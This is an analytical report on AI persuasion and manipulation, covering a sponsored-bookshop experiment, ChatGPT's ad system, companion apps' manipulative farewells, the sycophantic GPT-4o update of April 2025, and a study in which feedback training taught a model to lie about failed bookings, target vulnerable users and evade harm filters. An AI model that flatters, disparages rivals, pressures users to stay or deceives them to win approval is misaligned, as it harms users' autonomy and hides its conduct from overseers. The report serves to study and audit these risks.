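On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. If a shopper asked for a mystery set somewhere cold, for example, the chatbot might write a long paragraph about the sponsored book's Arctic nights and how well they suit this reader, then describe a rival as a detective novel that some people find slow. When the sponsorship was labelled, the models occasionally also presented it as a sign of quality.

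Playing down the unsponsored books was more closely associated with sales of sponsored books than praise was. With the other strategies held constant, shoppers whose chatbot hedged only about unsponsored books were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored one than shoppers whose chatbot hedged about all books equally. The difference was 19 points for understated descriptions and 12 points for personalisation. These are only associations, because the models chose their strategies during the conversation, and a shopper who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the model to dismiss the rest. Praise for sponsored books was nearly universal, so the analysis could hardly measure its effect.

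When the models had to hide their aim, they mostly stopped treating the unsponsored books so perfunctorily (the gap fell from 42 points to 8), and they personalised about half as much. The change in strategies accounts for 57% of the difference in sales between open and concealed persuasion.

This persuasion differed from that in the political experiments, where the number of factual claims explained most of the effect. Here the language about sponsored books was less analytical than that about the others. This persuasion is also easier to call manipulation. Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, the extra warnings about the other books can't have reflected their merits. Each warning may have been true, but the overall comparison was misleading, and shoppers relied on it to choose.

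### What the shoppers' choices were worth to them

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book in each condition. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the chatbots would increase this share, but the differences between conditions were not significant. Participants enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, but chatbot users were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it soon.

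Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, because shoppers who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often. But the persuaded shoppers may instead have valued the sponsored book as little as they would have valued any other, which would explain the result just as well. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book of their own choice, even though the average book in the catalogue was priced at $7.40. Most of them evidently didn't care much about the book, and it is easy to switch people between things they hardly want.

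The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the persuasion conditions, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was smaller among shoppers who had seen only placement in a chat, and the fall in the search condition could be due to chance. Some people minded the persuasion once they knew about it, but most of those who had chosen the book kept it.

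If these results hold in real shops, the first to lose would be sellers who don't pay for promotion. The chatbot distorted the buyers' decisions, which El-Sayed and colleagues call a process harm, but there is little sign of an outcome harm, because the buyers chose a free book from a list of well-liked ones. (Delivery problems led the researchers to give them the book's price in cash instead, but nobody knew that when choosing.) The experiment covered one session and one cheap kind of product, and the models favoured the sponsored books because the researchers had instructed them to. It is evidence of what a shop could do with these models, but it did not measure how often shops do it.

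### Whether labels protect buyers

The obvious remedy is to make sellers label what they promote. In the experiment, participants chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time without labels and 55.5% of the time with a warning and visible labels, a difference that is not statistically significant. The margin of error includes both no fall and a fall of about 12 points, so labels may help a little. The comparison is also weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. The labelled condition ran in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January, as part of a separate study.

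A shopper who picks a book labelled as sponsored hasn't necessarily been manipulated. The sponsored books were as good as the rest, and a person can know that a shop is promoting a thriller and still want to read it. The low detection score in this condition is also ambiguous, because participants had to say whether they had noticed "bias", and some may not have used that word for a promotion the shop had openly announced.

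Still, shoppers who were shown labels chose sponsored books almost three times as often as chance would predict. The models hedged about the other books just as much when the sponsored ones were labelled, which is probably the main reason labels protect so little. A shopper can learn from the label to be careful with the chatbot's praise of one book, but not that the chatbot has also run down the four unlabelled ones. To correct for that, the shopper would have to distrust everything the chatbot had said, which would make asking it pointless.

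### Steering people towards options that are bad for them

Choosing the sponsored books at random made the experiment a clean test of influence, but it also meant that nobody was steered to a worse product. Sabour and colleagues (2025) studied steering towards harmful options with 233 participants who faced financial and emotional decisions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study, people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden manipulative objective shifted towards the harmful options. The hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. Similarly, the models in the bookshop experiment found effective sales techniques without being taught them. With so few participants, the study is better evidence that such steering is possible than of how strong it is.

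Shen and colleagues ran a larger study, with 1,035 people in the US and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful or helpful to the user. The harmful commercial incentive was to push premium products and unnecessary spending, and the helpful version was to point out cheaper options. The other incentives concerned overwork, privacy, the system designer's worldview and emotional reliance on the chatbot, itself a commercial aim. In some conversations the model also received the participant's personal profile. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

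The researchers then tried to predict how much each person's belief changed, using automated tools that other groups had built to detect manipulation. A rating of how persuasive the conversation looked correlated only weakly with the change in belief (0.14), and the presence of a known unethical strategy had a correlation of about zero. Akbulut and colleagues had found something similar when they counted manipulative cues. Language models that estimated the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, but they consistently underestimated how much people's beliefs changed. A company that scans its chatbot's messages for manipulative phrases could therefore miss most of the conversations that change people's minds.

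These correlations use the size of the change regardless of its direction, so they don't show whether harmful incentives worked better or worse than helpful ones. Some of the statements are also more harmful to believe than others. Someone who comes to think that high-risk investments are generally beneficial could lose a lot of money, but "AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning" may be true. Participants also lose nothing by giving a rating.

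Without a new experiment, it is hard to say whether the bookshop effect would be larger or smaller for a pension or a used car. People think harder about expensive purchases, which should make buyers harder to steer. But they also tend to know less about pensions than about novels, so they depend more on advice. Salvi and colleagues list financial products among the things still to test.

### How ChatGPT chooses and shows advertisements

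OpenAI has a strong reason to sell advertising. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and most of them don't pay. It announced its plans in January 2026 and began testing ads in the US in February. The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI reported on 31 August that it was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and by late October the ads had reached 89 countries.

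OpenAI's engineers described how ChatGPT selects ads in a post of 21 October. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for things the user might want to buy. The system uses these queries to retrieve possible ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best ones in an auction, which picks the winner and sets the price. Often there is no suitable ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Advertisers can give hints about where an ad might fit, but they see only totals such as views and clicks, not the conversations or the queries.

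Asad Awan, who leads the product and engineering work on OpenAI's ads, explained in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that a more relevant or more popular brand can beat a higher bidder. He gave the example of a user who plans a trip to Yosemite and mentions hiking. The system might show an ad for hiking shoes, possibly days later, when the shoes are on sale and the user is asking for help with a work email. For users who allow personalised ads, the system also uses non-sensitive information from past conversations. Personalised ads are not available at first in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

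OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about the user's health, mental health or politics. There are millions of requests per minute, so other models have to enforce this rule. For instance, they are trained to distinguish a person describing their own depression, who should see no ads, from one reading about mental illness in general, who may see some.

The winning ad appears with a label below ChatGPT's answer. Since the autumn, ads have also appeared while users wait for ChatGPT to create an image. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reproduces one from 10 November, shown under the words "Here's an ad while we create your image". The ad disappeared when the image was ready. It was for pet food, although the conversation of the user who reported it had nothing to do with dogs. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reports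 that OpenAI is also testing several ads in some responses.

With the new format, OpenAI repeated its commitment that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Linking Visual Ads With ChatGPT Images* (2026). The company calls this "answer independence" and lists it among the five principles of its advertising business. According to the engineers' post, the software is meant to ensure this by keeping the services, models and code that handle ads separate from those that write the replies. Even the short neutral introduction to each ad comes from a different model.

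### Why a separate ad differs from a sponsored answer

The ad system uses information from the conversation, but OpenAI has committed to keeping ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI keeps that commitment, an advertiser can buy the space under an answer about hiking shoes, but it can't buy a better review for itself or a worse one for its competitor. The user can skip the ad and still have the whole answer.

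The e-book experiment gives an idea of how much it matters whether the model itself promotes a product. The condition most like ChatGPT's ads is chat placement, in which the sponsored book came first but the model described every book neutrally. There, 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% when the model argued for the labelled sponsored books. The parallel isn't exact, because the experiment promoted random books, while OpenAI matches ads to what the user seems to want, which should sell more. But a well-matched ad still doesn't change the model's advice, and most of the effect in the experiment came from the advice.

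Keeping ads separate from the model's answers protects buyers more than labelling ads does, though company statements often mention the two together. A label can show where a separate ad ends, but it can't show where the advertising ends in a sponsored answer, because that advertising also includes what the model leaves out about other products.

Two of OpenAI's newer products make it harder to keep advertising separate from advice. One is Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. This is closer to the labelled persuasion in the bookshop than to an ad under an answer. A user who knows that a shoe company sponsors the agent may treat it like a salesman in a shoe shop, who doesn't pretend to be an independent adviser. But the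 agent appears in the same product that gave independent advice a moment earlier, and users may not distinguish between the two.

The other product is an assistant called "dots", which can suggest things without being asked and buy them. OpenAI has not ruled out ads in it, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, though the company doesn't currently use information from the assistant to target ads. An assistant that picks one pair of shoes and pays for them leaves no space for an ad beneath the answer. If an advertiser could pay to be considered, the payment would affect the recommendation. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, thinks OpenAI should then have to disclose the incentives. The bookshop experiment gives reason to doubt that disclosure would be enough.

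### What would show that ads had influenced the answers

Almost everything known about the separation between ads and answers comes from OpenAI. Two outside firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, are preparing to check whether ads appear in suitable surroundings, which matters to advertisers, but they will not test whether the answers are independent of the ads.

Critics see little reason to trust OpenAI's promise. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to technology companies' record of putting advertising revenue before ethics, and to internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the good of humanity* recalls that Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2011 and still let data on up to 87 million people reach Cambridge Analytica.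 These are good reasons to check OpenAI's claim, but not evidence that it is false. OpenAI also has a reason to keep its promise, at least while people would notice if it didn't, because users can easily leave. In January 2026 people downloaded Claude, the chatbot of its rival Anthropic, about 63,000 times a day, according to figures in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. After Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots during the Super Bowl, daily downloads more than tripled, peaking at about 225,000.

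If a brand appeared more often in ChatGPT's answers after it started advertising, while similar brands that didn't advertise appeared about as often as before, that would be some evidence that advertising influences recommendations. A product launch might still explain both the campaign and the increase. A single screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser is much weaker evidence, because popular brands tend to get recommended and also have money for ads.

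A randomised test would avoid this problem. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* reports that OpenAI is working with measurement firms on experiments that compare regions to find out whether ads cause additional sales. An auditor could use the same regions. If a shoe company advertised in a random half of them, the auditor would ask ChatGPT the same questions about running shoes in both halves and compare how often the answers mentioned the brand. If the brand normally appeared in 20% of answers, about 6,500 answers from each half would usually be enough to detect a rise to 22%.

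An auditor should also compare how many words and warnings each brand receives, because counting mentions would not be enough. In the bookshop, all five books appeared on the screen, and the model favoured one by adding caveats to the others and describing them briefly. Keeping a rival on the list but adding a remark about its durability would be the kind of change that shoppers failed to notice.

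Advertising could also influence ChatGPT's answers through training, even if the software for ads and answers is entirely separate. Suppose OpenAI tried two versions of ChatGPT and kept the one that earned more from ads. That version might ask more questions about what the user plans to buy, or speak more warmly of shopping in general. No advertiser would have paid for any particular answer, and the regional test would not detect the change, because it would affect all regions and brands alike. Only OpenAI's own records could settle whether this happens, by showing which measures decide whether a new version is released, what the training rewards, and what the model receives as input besides the user's messages. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour for shopping agents, but an audit of ChatGPT would also have to cover its training.

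## Keeping users talking: companion apps when the user says goodbye

Companies that run companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer and come back sooner, whereas a shop needs a customer's attention only until the sale. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

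People often talk to companion apps as they would to a friend, and some say goodbye before they leave. The app's reply is a last chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) counted these goodbyes, tested how six apps answered them, and ran three experiments on 3,458 American adults.

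### How often people say goodbye

The researchers searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These expressions appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early general chatbot, in 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app devoted to well-being. The Flourish figure is the most useful of the three because it comes from people using a companion app in ordinary life.

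In the longest conversations, the share rose above half. De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. They may be right, but they searched whole conversations, and longer ones have more places where "bye" can appear.

### How six apps answered

To test the apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times for each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they agreed almost every time. In the paper's abstract, the researchers call these goodbyes "1,200 real farewells", but no human users took part.

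PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. Press reports and later papers repeat an average of 37.4%, which leaves out Flourish. The average for all six apps is 31.2%.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
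| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% |
| Restraining the user in words | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

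The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic. The most common tactic, with replies like "You're leaving already?", is also the mildest, and some readers would consider it polite. Even without that category, at least 24.6% of goodbyes to the five apps received a reply that used another tactic.

However, most conversations contain no goodbye. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often as Flourish users do, the apps respond to a goodbye with manipulation in roughly 4% of conversations.

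### What the replies achieved

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the test of the apps, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

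| Jessie's reply | Time after the goodbye (seconds) | Messages sent | Words written | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 46 |
| Something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 48 |
| Hurting the chatbot | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 70 |

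All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The paper's best-known result, that such replies increase engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent after the reply that hinted at something more. The ratio is so large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds, and participants wrote only 17 words in all.

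These participants also said goodbye because the software told them to when their paid time was up, not because they had decided to leave. They may have had nothing pressing to do next, and someone who had to be somewhere would probably be harder to keep talking. The experiment shows that the replies have an effect, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many minutes they add in daily use.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on people having had time to grow fond of the chatbot. Guilt-based pleas might work better after months of use, which a single session can't test.

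### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In the experiment on the hint, receiving it raised participants' curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but the enjoyment they expected from continuing stayed near 57. In the main experiment, people whom the manipulative replies made angry wrote more messages and more words but didn't stay longer, which suggests that they told the chatbot off and left. Guilt explained none of the effect.

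Curiosity seems to explain less than the paper's summary implies. In the paper's statistical model, curiosity accounts for only 6 to 7 seconds of the additional time. If the hint added about as much time as it did in the main experiment (82 seconds), most of the effect came from something that the ratings of curiosity and enjoyment did not capture.

Politeness is a plausible reason that people keep replying after they say goodbye. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was courteous about it. When the chatbot Jessie wrote that it feared being left alone, one participant replied, "You have been more than enough". Everyone in this sample who received a hint that the chatbot had something more to say showed curiosity, often by asking what it was. But "Sure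 what is it?" is also the normal answer to anyone who announces one more thing, and each polite answer gives the chatbot another turn.

### What manipulative replies cost the company

Restraint and claims of hurt made participants who read the exchanges much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn other people about it. They were also more likely to think the company deserved to be sued, with the rating rising from 17 for a neutral reply to 37 for restraint and 31 for claims of hurt.

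The hint had none of these drawbacks, although people did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. It also kept people talking the longest. A company that tested different farewells and dropped those that drew complaints would therefore drop the grabbing and pleading but keep the hint.

People might react differently to a real app that does this every evening. One user interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, had learned about manipulative goodbyes and said this "has started to push me away from those platforms". In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), most participants rejected manipulative behaviour by chatbots, but a smaller group noticed it and accepted or even welcomed it, often because they liked the comfort or validation.

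### Designed, learned or copied

De Freitas and colleagues sometimes write as if the companies use these tactics deliberately, but they list the cause among the questions for future research. It could be any of the three causes of manipulation that Jones and Bergen name: an instruction in the system prompt, a reward during training, or imitation of the training text, which includes many examples of clingy partners.

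Some of the replies look like imitation. The chatbot that grabbed the user's arm put the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, which let users create characters, the researchers picked popular ones from the screen. A character written as a jealous boyfriend would probably object when his partner left, whatever the company wanted. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Replika offers a single companion rather than a catalogue, and it had a higher rate than Character.ai.

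Companion apps can do without such replies. Flourish gave none in 200 attempts, so its true rate is very probably below 2%. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, meaning that its charter includes a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that Flourish avoided these replies because it focuses on wellness instead of retention. That is plausible, but with only one such app, the cause could also be its underlying model or the lack of role-play.

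Other features of companion apps are certainly deliberate, because programmers had to build them. Rauh and colleagues examined five popular apps in November 2025, recording each screen and noting manipulative design. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. HiWaifu suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat. The researchers also told the chatbots they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply began, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

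Each of these replies was a single message, so they can't show how often the apps respond this way. The daily rewards prove that companies want people to return, but not that anyone wrote Nomi's plea. To find out whether someone did, an investigator would need the system prompt, the same model's replies without that prompt, and the company's records of which versions it tested and why it kept the one it chose.

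### Whether a longer session harms the user

None of the experiments measured harm. An extra minute and a half with a chatbot is not harmful in itself, and De Freitas's earlier research found that companions can relieve loneliness. Process harm is easier to establish. A model that claims to have one more thing to say usually has nothing prepared, and will make something up if the user asks. A plea such as "I need you" misrepresents a program as a person who will suffer. Both replies rely on the user's curiosity or politeness to keep them talking just after they have said they are leaving.

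Any harm from being kept talking depends on who is trying to leave and why. A teenager who should be asleep loses more from another half hour of chat than a retired person with a free afternoon. De Freitas and colleagues recommend studying teenagers and long-term use for this reason. Whether heavy use leads to loneliness or dependence is a separate question that needs longer trials.

The content of a reply may also matter more than how long it keeps the user talking. After the main experiment, a participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's farewell reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left. A dozen-word message could distress someone with that history even if they closed the app at once.

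### Manipulative design in general-purpose assistants

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, extended the question to assistants such as ChatGPT (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). The term "dark pattern" comes from web design and means a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being, such as a huge "accept" button next to a tiny "decline". Joshi and colleagues also include patterns that nobody intended.

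They began with published lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and worked out how each might appear in one. The resulting 37 patterns concern personal data, misleading information, prolonged use, false emotional connection and spending. They illustrated the patterns with press reports, earlier research and a few conversations of their own.

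Several examples come from general-purpose assistants. When the researchers told Meta AI that they had a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may read chats. ChatGPT shows a reminder to take a break after long use, but the reminder has a large black button labeled "Keep chatting", and the option to leave is in small text that reads "This was helpful". ChatGPT has also ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is".

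The teaser is the closest parallel to the companion apps' most effective farewell, because it also withholds something to make the user write again. Other examples are weaker. Joshi and colleagues classify ChatGPT's and Claude's requests for room dimensions as a dark pattern, but the user wanted advice on furniture, and good advice depends on the size of the room. They also include ChatGPT's offer to interpret a medical report, although ChatGPT advised the user to leave out their name.

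The report usefully catalogues patterns to look for, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers describe their examples as illustrative, and they have none for some patterns. For instance, they found no evidence that companies time advertisements to users' vulnerable moments or threaten to delete a companion's memories unless the user pays. Their figures on goodbyes come from De Freitas and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm that team's findings.

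In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 general-purpose models 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies for nine undesirable behaviours. One was the "engagement hook", any tactic that prolongs the conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. xAI's Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus models stayed at around 30% from February to September 2026.

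These rates are higher than users would see in everyday conversations, because the researchers selected messages that had already led older models to fail. The rates also include faults other than hooks, such as flattery and claims to have feelings. The benchmark mainly covers the start of a conversation, not its end. The test of the companion apps needed only four exchanges and a goodbye, so it would be easy to repeat with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

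## Learning to please: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user approval

Training on users' reactions may explain why companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, and it can produce any other behaviour that users reward. In April 2025, it apparently helped make a ChatGPT update so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### How approval leads to flattery

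Training on user approval runs in a loop. Some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, the developer turns the clicks into a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of reply more likely. The adjusted model talks to more users, whose clicks are used in the next round. If flattering replies earn more thumbs-ups than frank ones, they become more common with every round.

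In notation, let x be the conversation so far, y a possible reply, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives that reply. R(x, y) is the reward. Training looks for the π with the highest average reward:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with y ~ π(y | x)

V(x, y) is how much a reply actually helps the user, which the developer can't observe directly. Training on approval also makes the model more helpful as long as R and V rank replies in the same order, but when they rank two replies differently, training favors the one with higher R, even though it helps the user less.

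Suppose many users show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank reply that points out the flaw gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them, and a reply that calls the plan brilliant gets one from 80%. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the average reward R is 0.2 for the frank reply and 0.6 for the flattering one. At first the model gives the frank reply 90% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^R, then rescales the two probabilities so they add up to 100%. The odds of flattery therefore grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, per round, and after ten rounds the model flatters 86% of users. The share of thumbs-ups has risen from 62% to 77%, so the product seems to have improved, but the share of users who hear about the flaw has fallen from 90% to 14%.

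Developers also reward qualities other than user approval, such as correctness or safety. Suppose a second signal gives the frank reply 1 and the flattering reply 0, and the developer multiplies this signal by a weight w before adding it to the approval score. The frank reply then totals 0.2 + w and the flattering reply 0.6, so the frank reply wins only if w is above 0.4. A modest change in the mix of signals can therefore reverse the effect of training, which makes the model franker at a weight of 0.5 and more flattering at 0.3.

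The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes predicted this problem before ChatGPT existed. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, she warned that training on "naive customer feedback" would tend to create systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions, even if nobody set out to build persuasive ones. She advised developers to avoid such training but saw that they would be tempted. Engagement is easy to train for, since conversations are short and feedback is plentiful. Her larger fear was that persuasive AI would entrench ideologies, and the events of 2025 provide little evidence about that.

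### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. OpenAI updated it every few months, testing many small changes separately and then combining them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the business-plan example, this would be a fall in w.

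OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from that feedback. Memory, which lets the model use facts from a user's past conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favorable test results and released the update anyway, which it later said was "the wrong call".

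The A/B test had the same weakness as the training. It counted thumbs-ups, preferences between two replies and how much people used the product, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery couldn't improve, such as whether the model still pointed out the flaw in a bad plan.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) describes how, by the weekend, people had noticed that ChatGPT was overly agreeable and gave long, often inappropriate praise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring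 the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

People in the A/B test liked a model that many others mocked a few days later. Perhaps a single compliment is pleasant, and people recognize it as flattery only after many more, or when they see a screenshot of the model giving the same praise to a terrible idea. If so, users noticed the problem with this update because its flattery was crude and everyone received it.

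### Press reports on engagement figures

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a less favourable account of the decision to launch. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

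The reporting and OpenAI's account agree that the company gave user metrics more weight than staff doubts, but they differ on why. OpenAI writes that it launched the update because people who tried it liked it, while the reporting describes a push for growth. How often people return to a chatbot is an even less reliable guide than a thumbs-up to whether it helps them, because they may return out of dependence.

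Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that in March, Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. These emails came before the April update, so withdrawing it probably didn't solve the whole problem. Some users came to harm during long conversations with GPT-4o, but the role of flattery in those cases is harder to study than flattery in a single reply.

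### An experiment with simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the update what training on user approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested this directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and rate its replies. They then trained it repeatedly on the positive and negative ratings.

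| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
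| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although it contradicted the model's safety training. The model learned to lie about bookings without being instructed to. Some replies happened to hide the error, the simulated users rated them well, and training made such replies more common. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

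Few real patients would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users approved of such replies and the rest disapproved. The model learned to encourage drug use only among the vulnerable 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this because x included a description of the user, so π(y | x) could differ between the two groups. Treating them differently earned the highest average reward, because encouraging everyone or no one would have lost the approval of one group.

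Targeting of this kind would be hard to notice in a company's figures. If all the vulnerable users switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by two percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. In the experiment, standard tests didn't detect the targeting either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Most users would also have no reason to complain about such a model, whereas the April update flattered everyone.

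### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer using this method could end up with a model that only looked safer.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and discard the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every situation. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user would eventually find out that a ticket didn't exist, but might never suspect that a question about the weather was manipulative. In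 the therapy and political conversations, the model still learned to be harmful from borderline replies that the filter let through.

The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. This is weak evidence of deliberate manipulation, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produces the answer.

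### What the simulation leaves open

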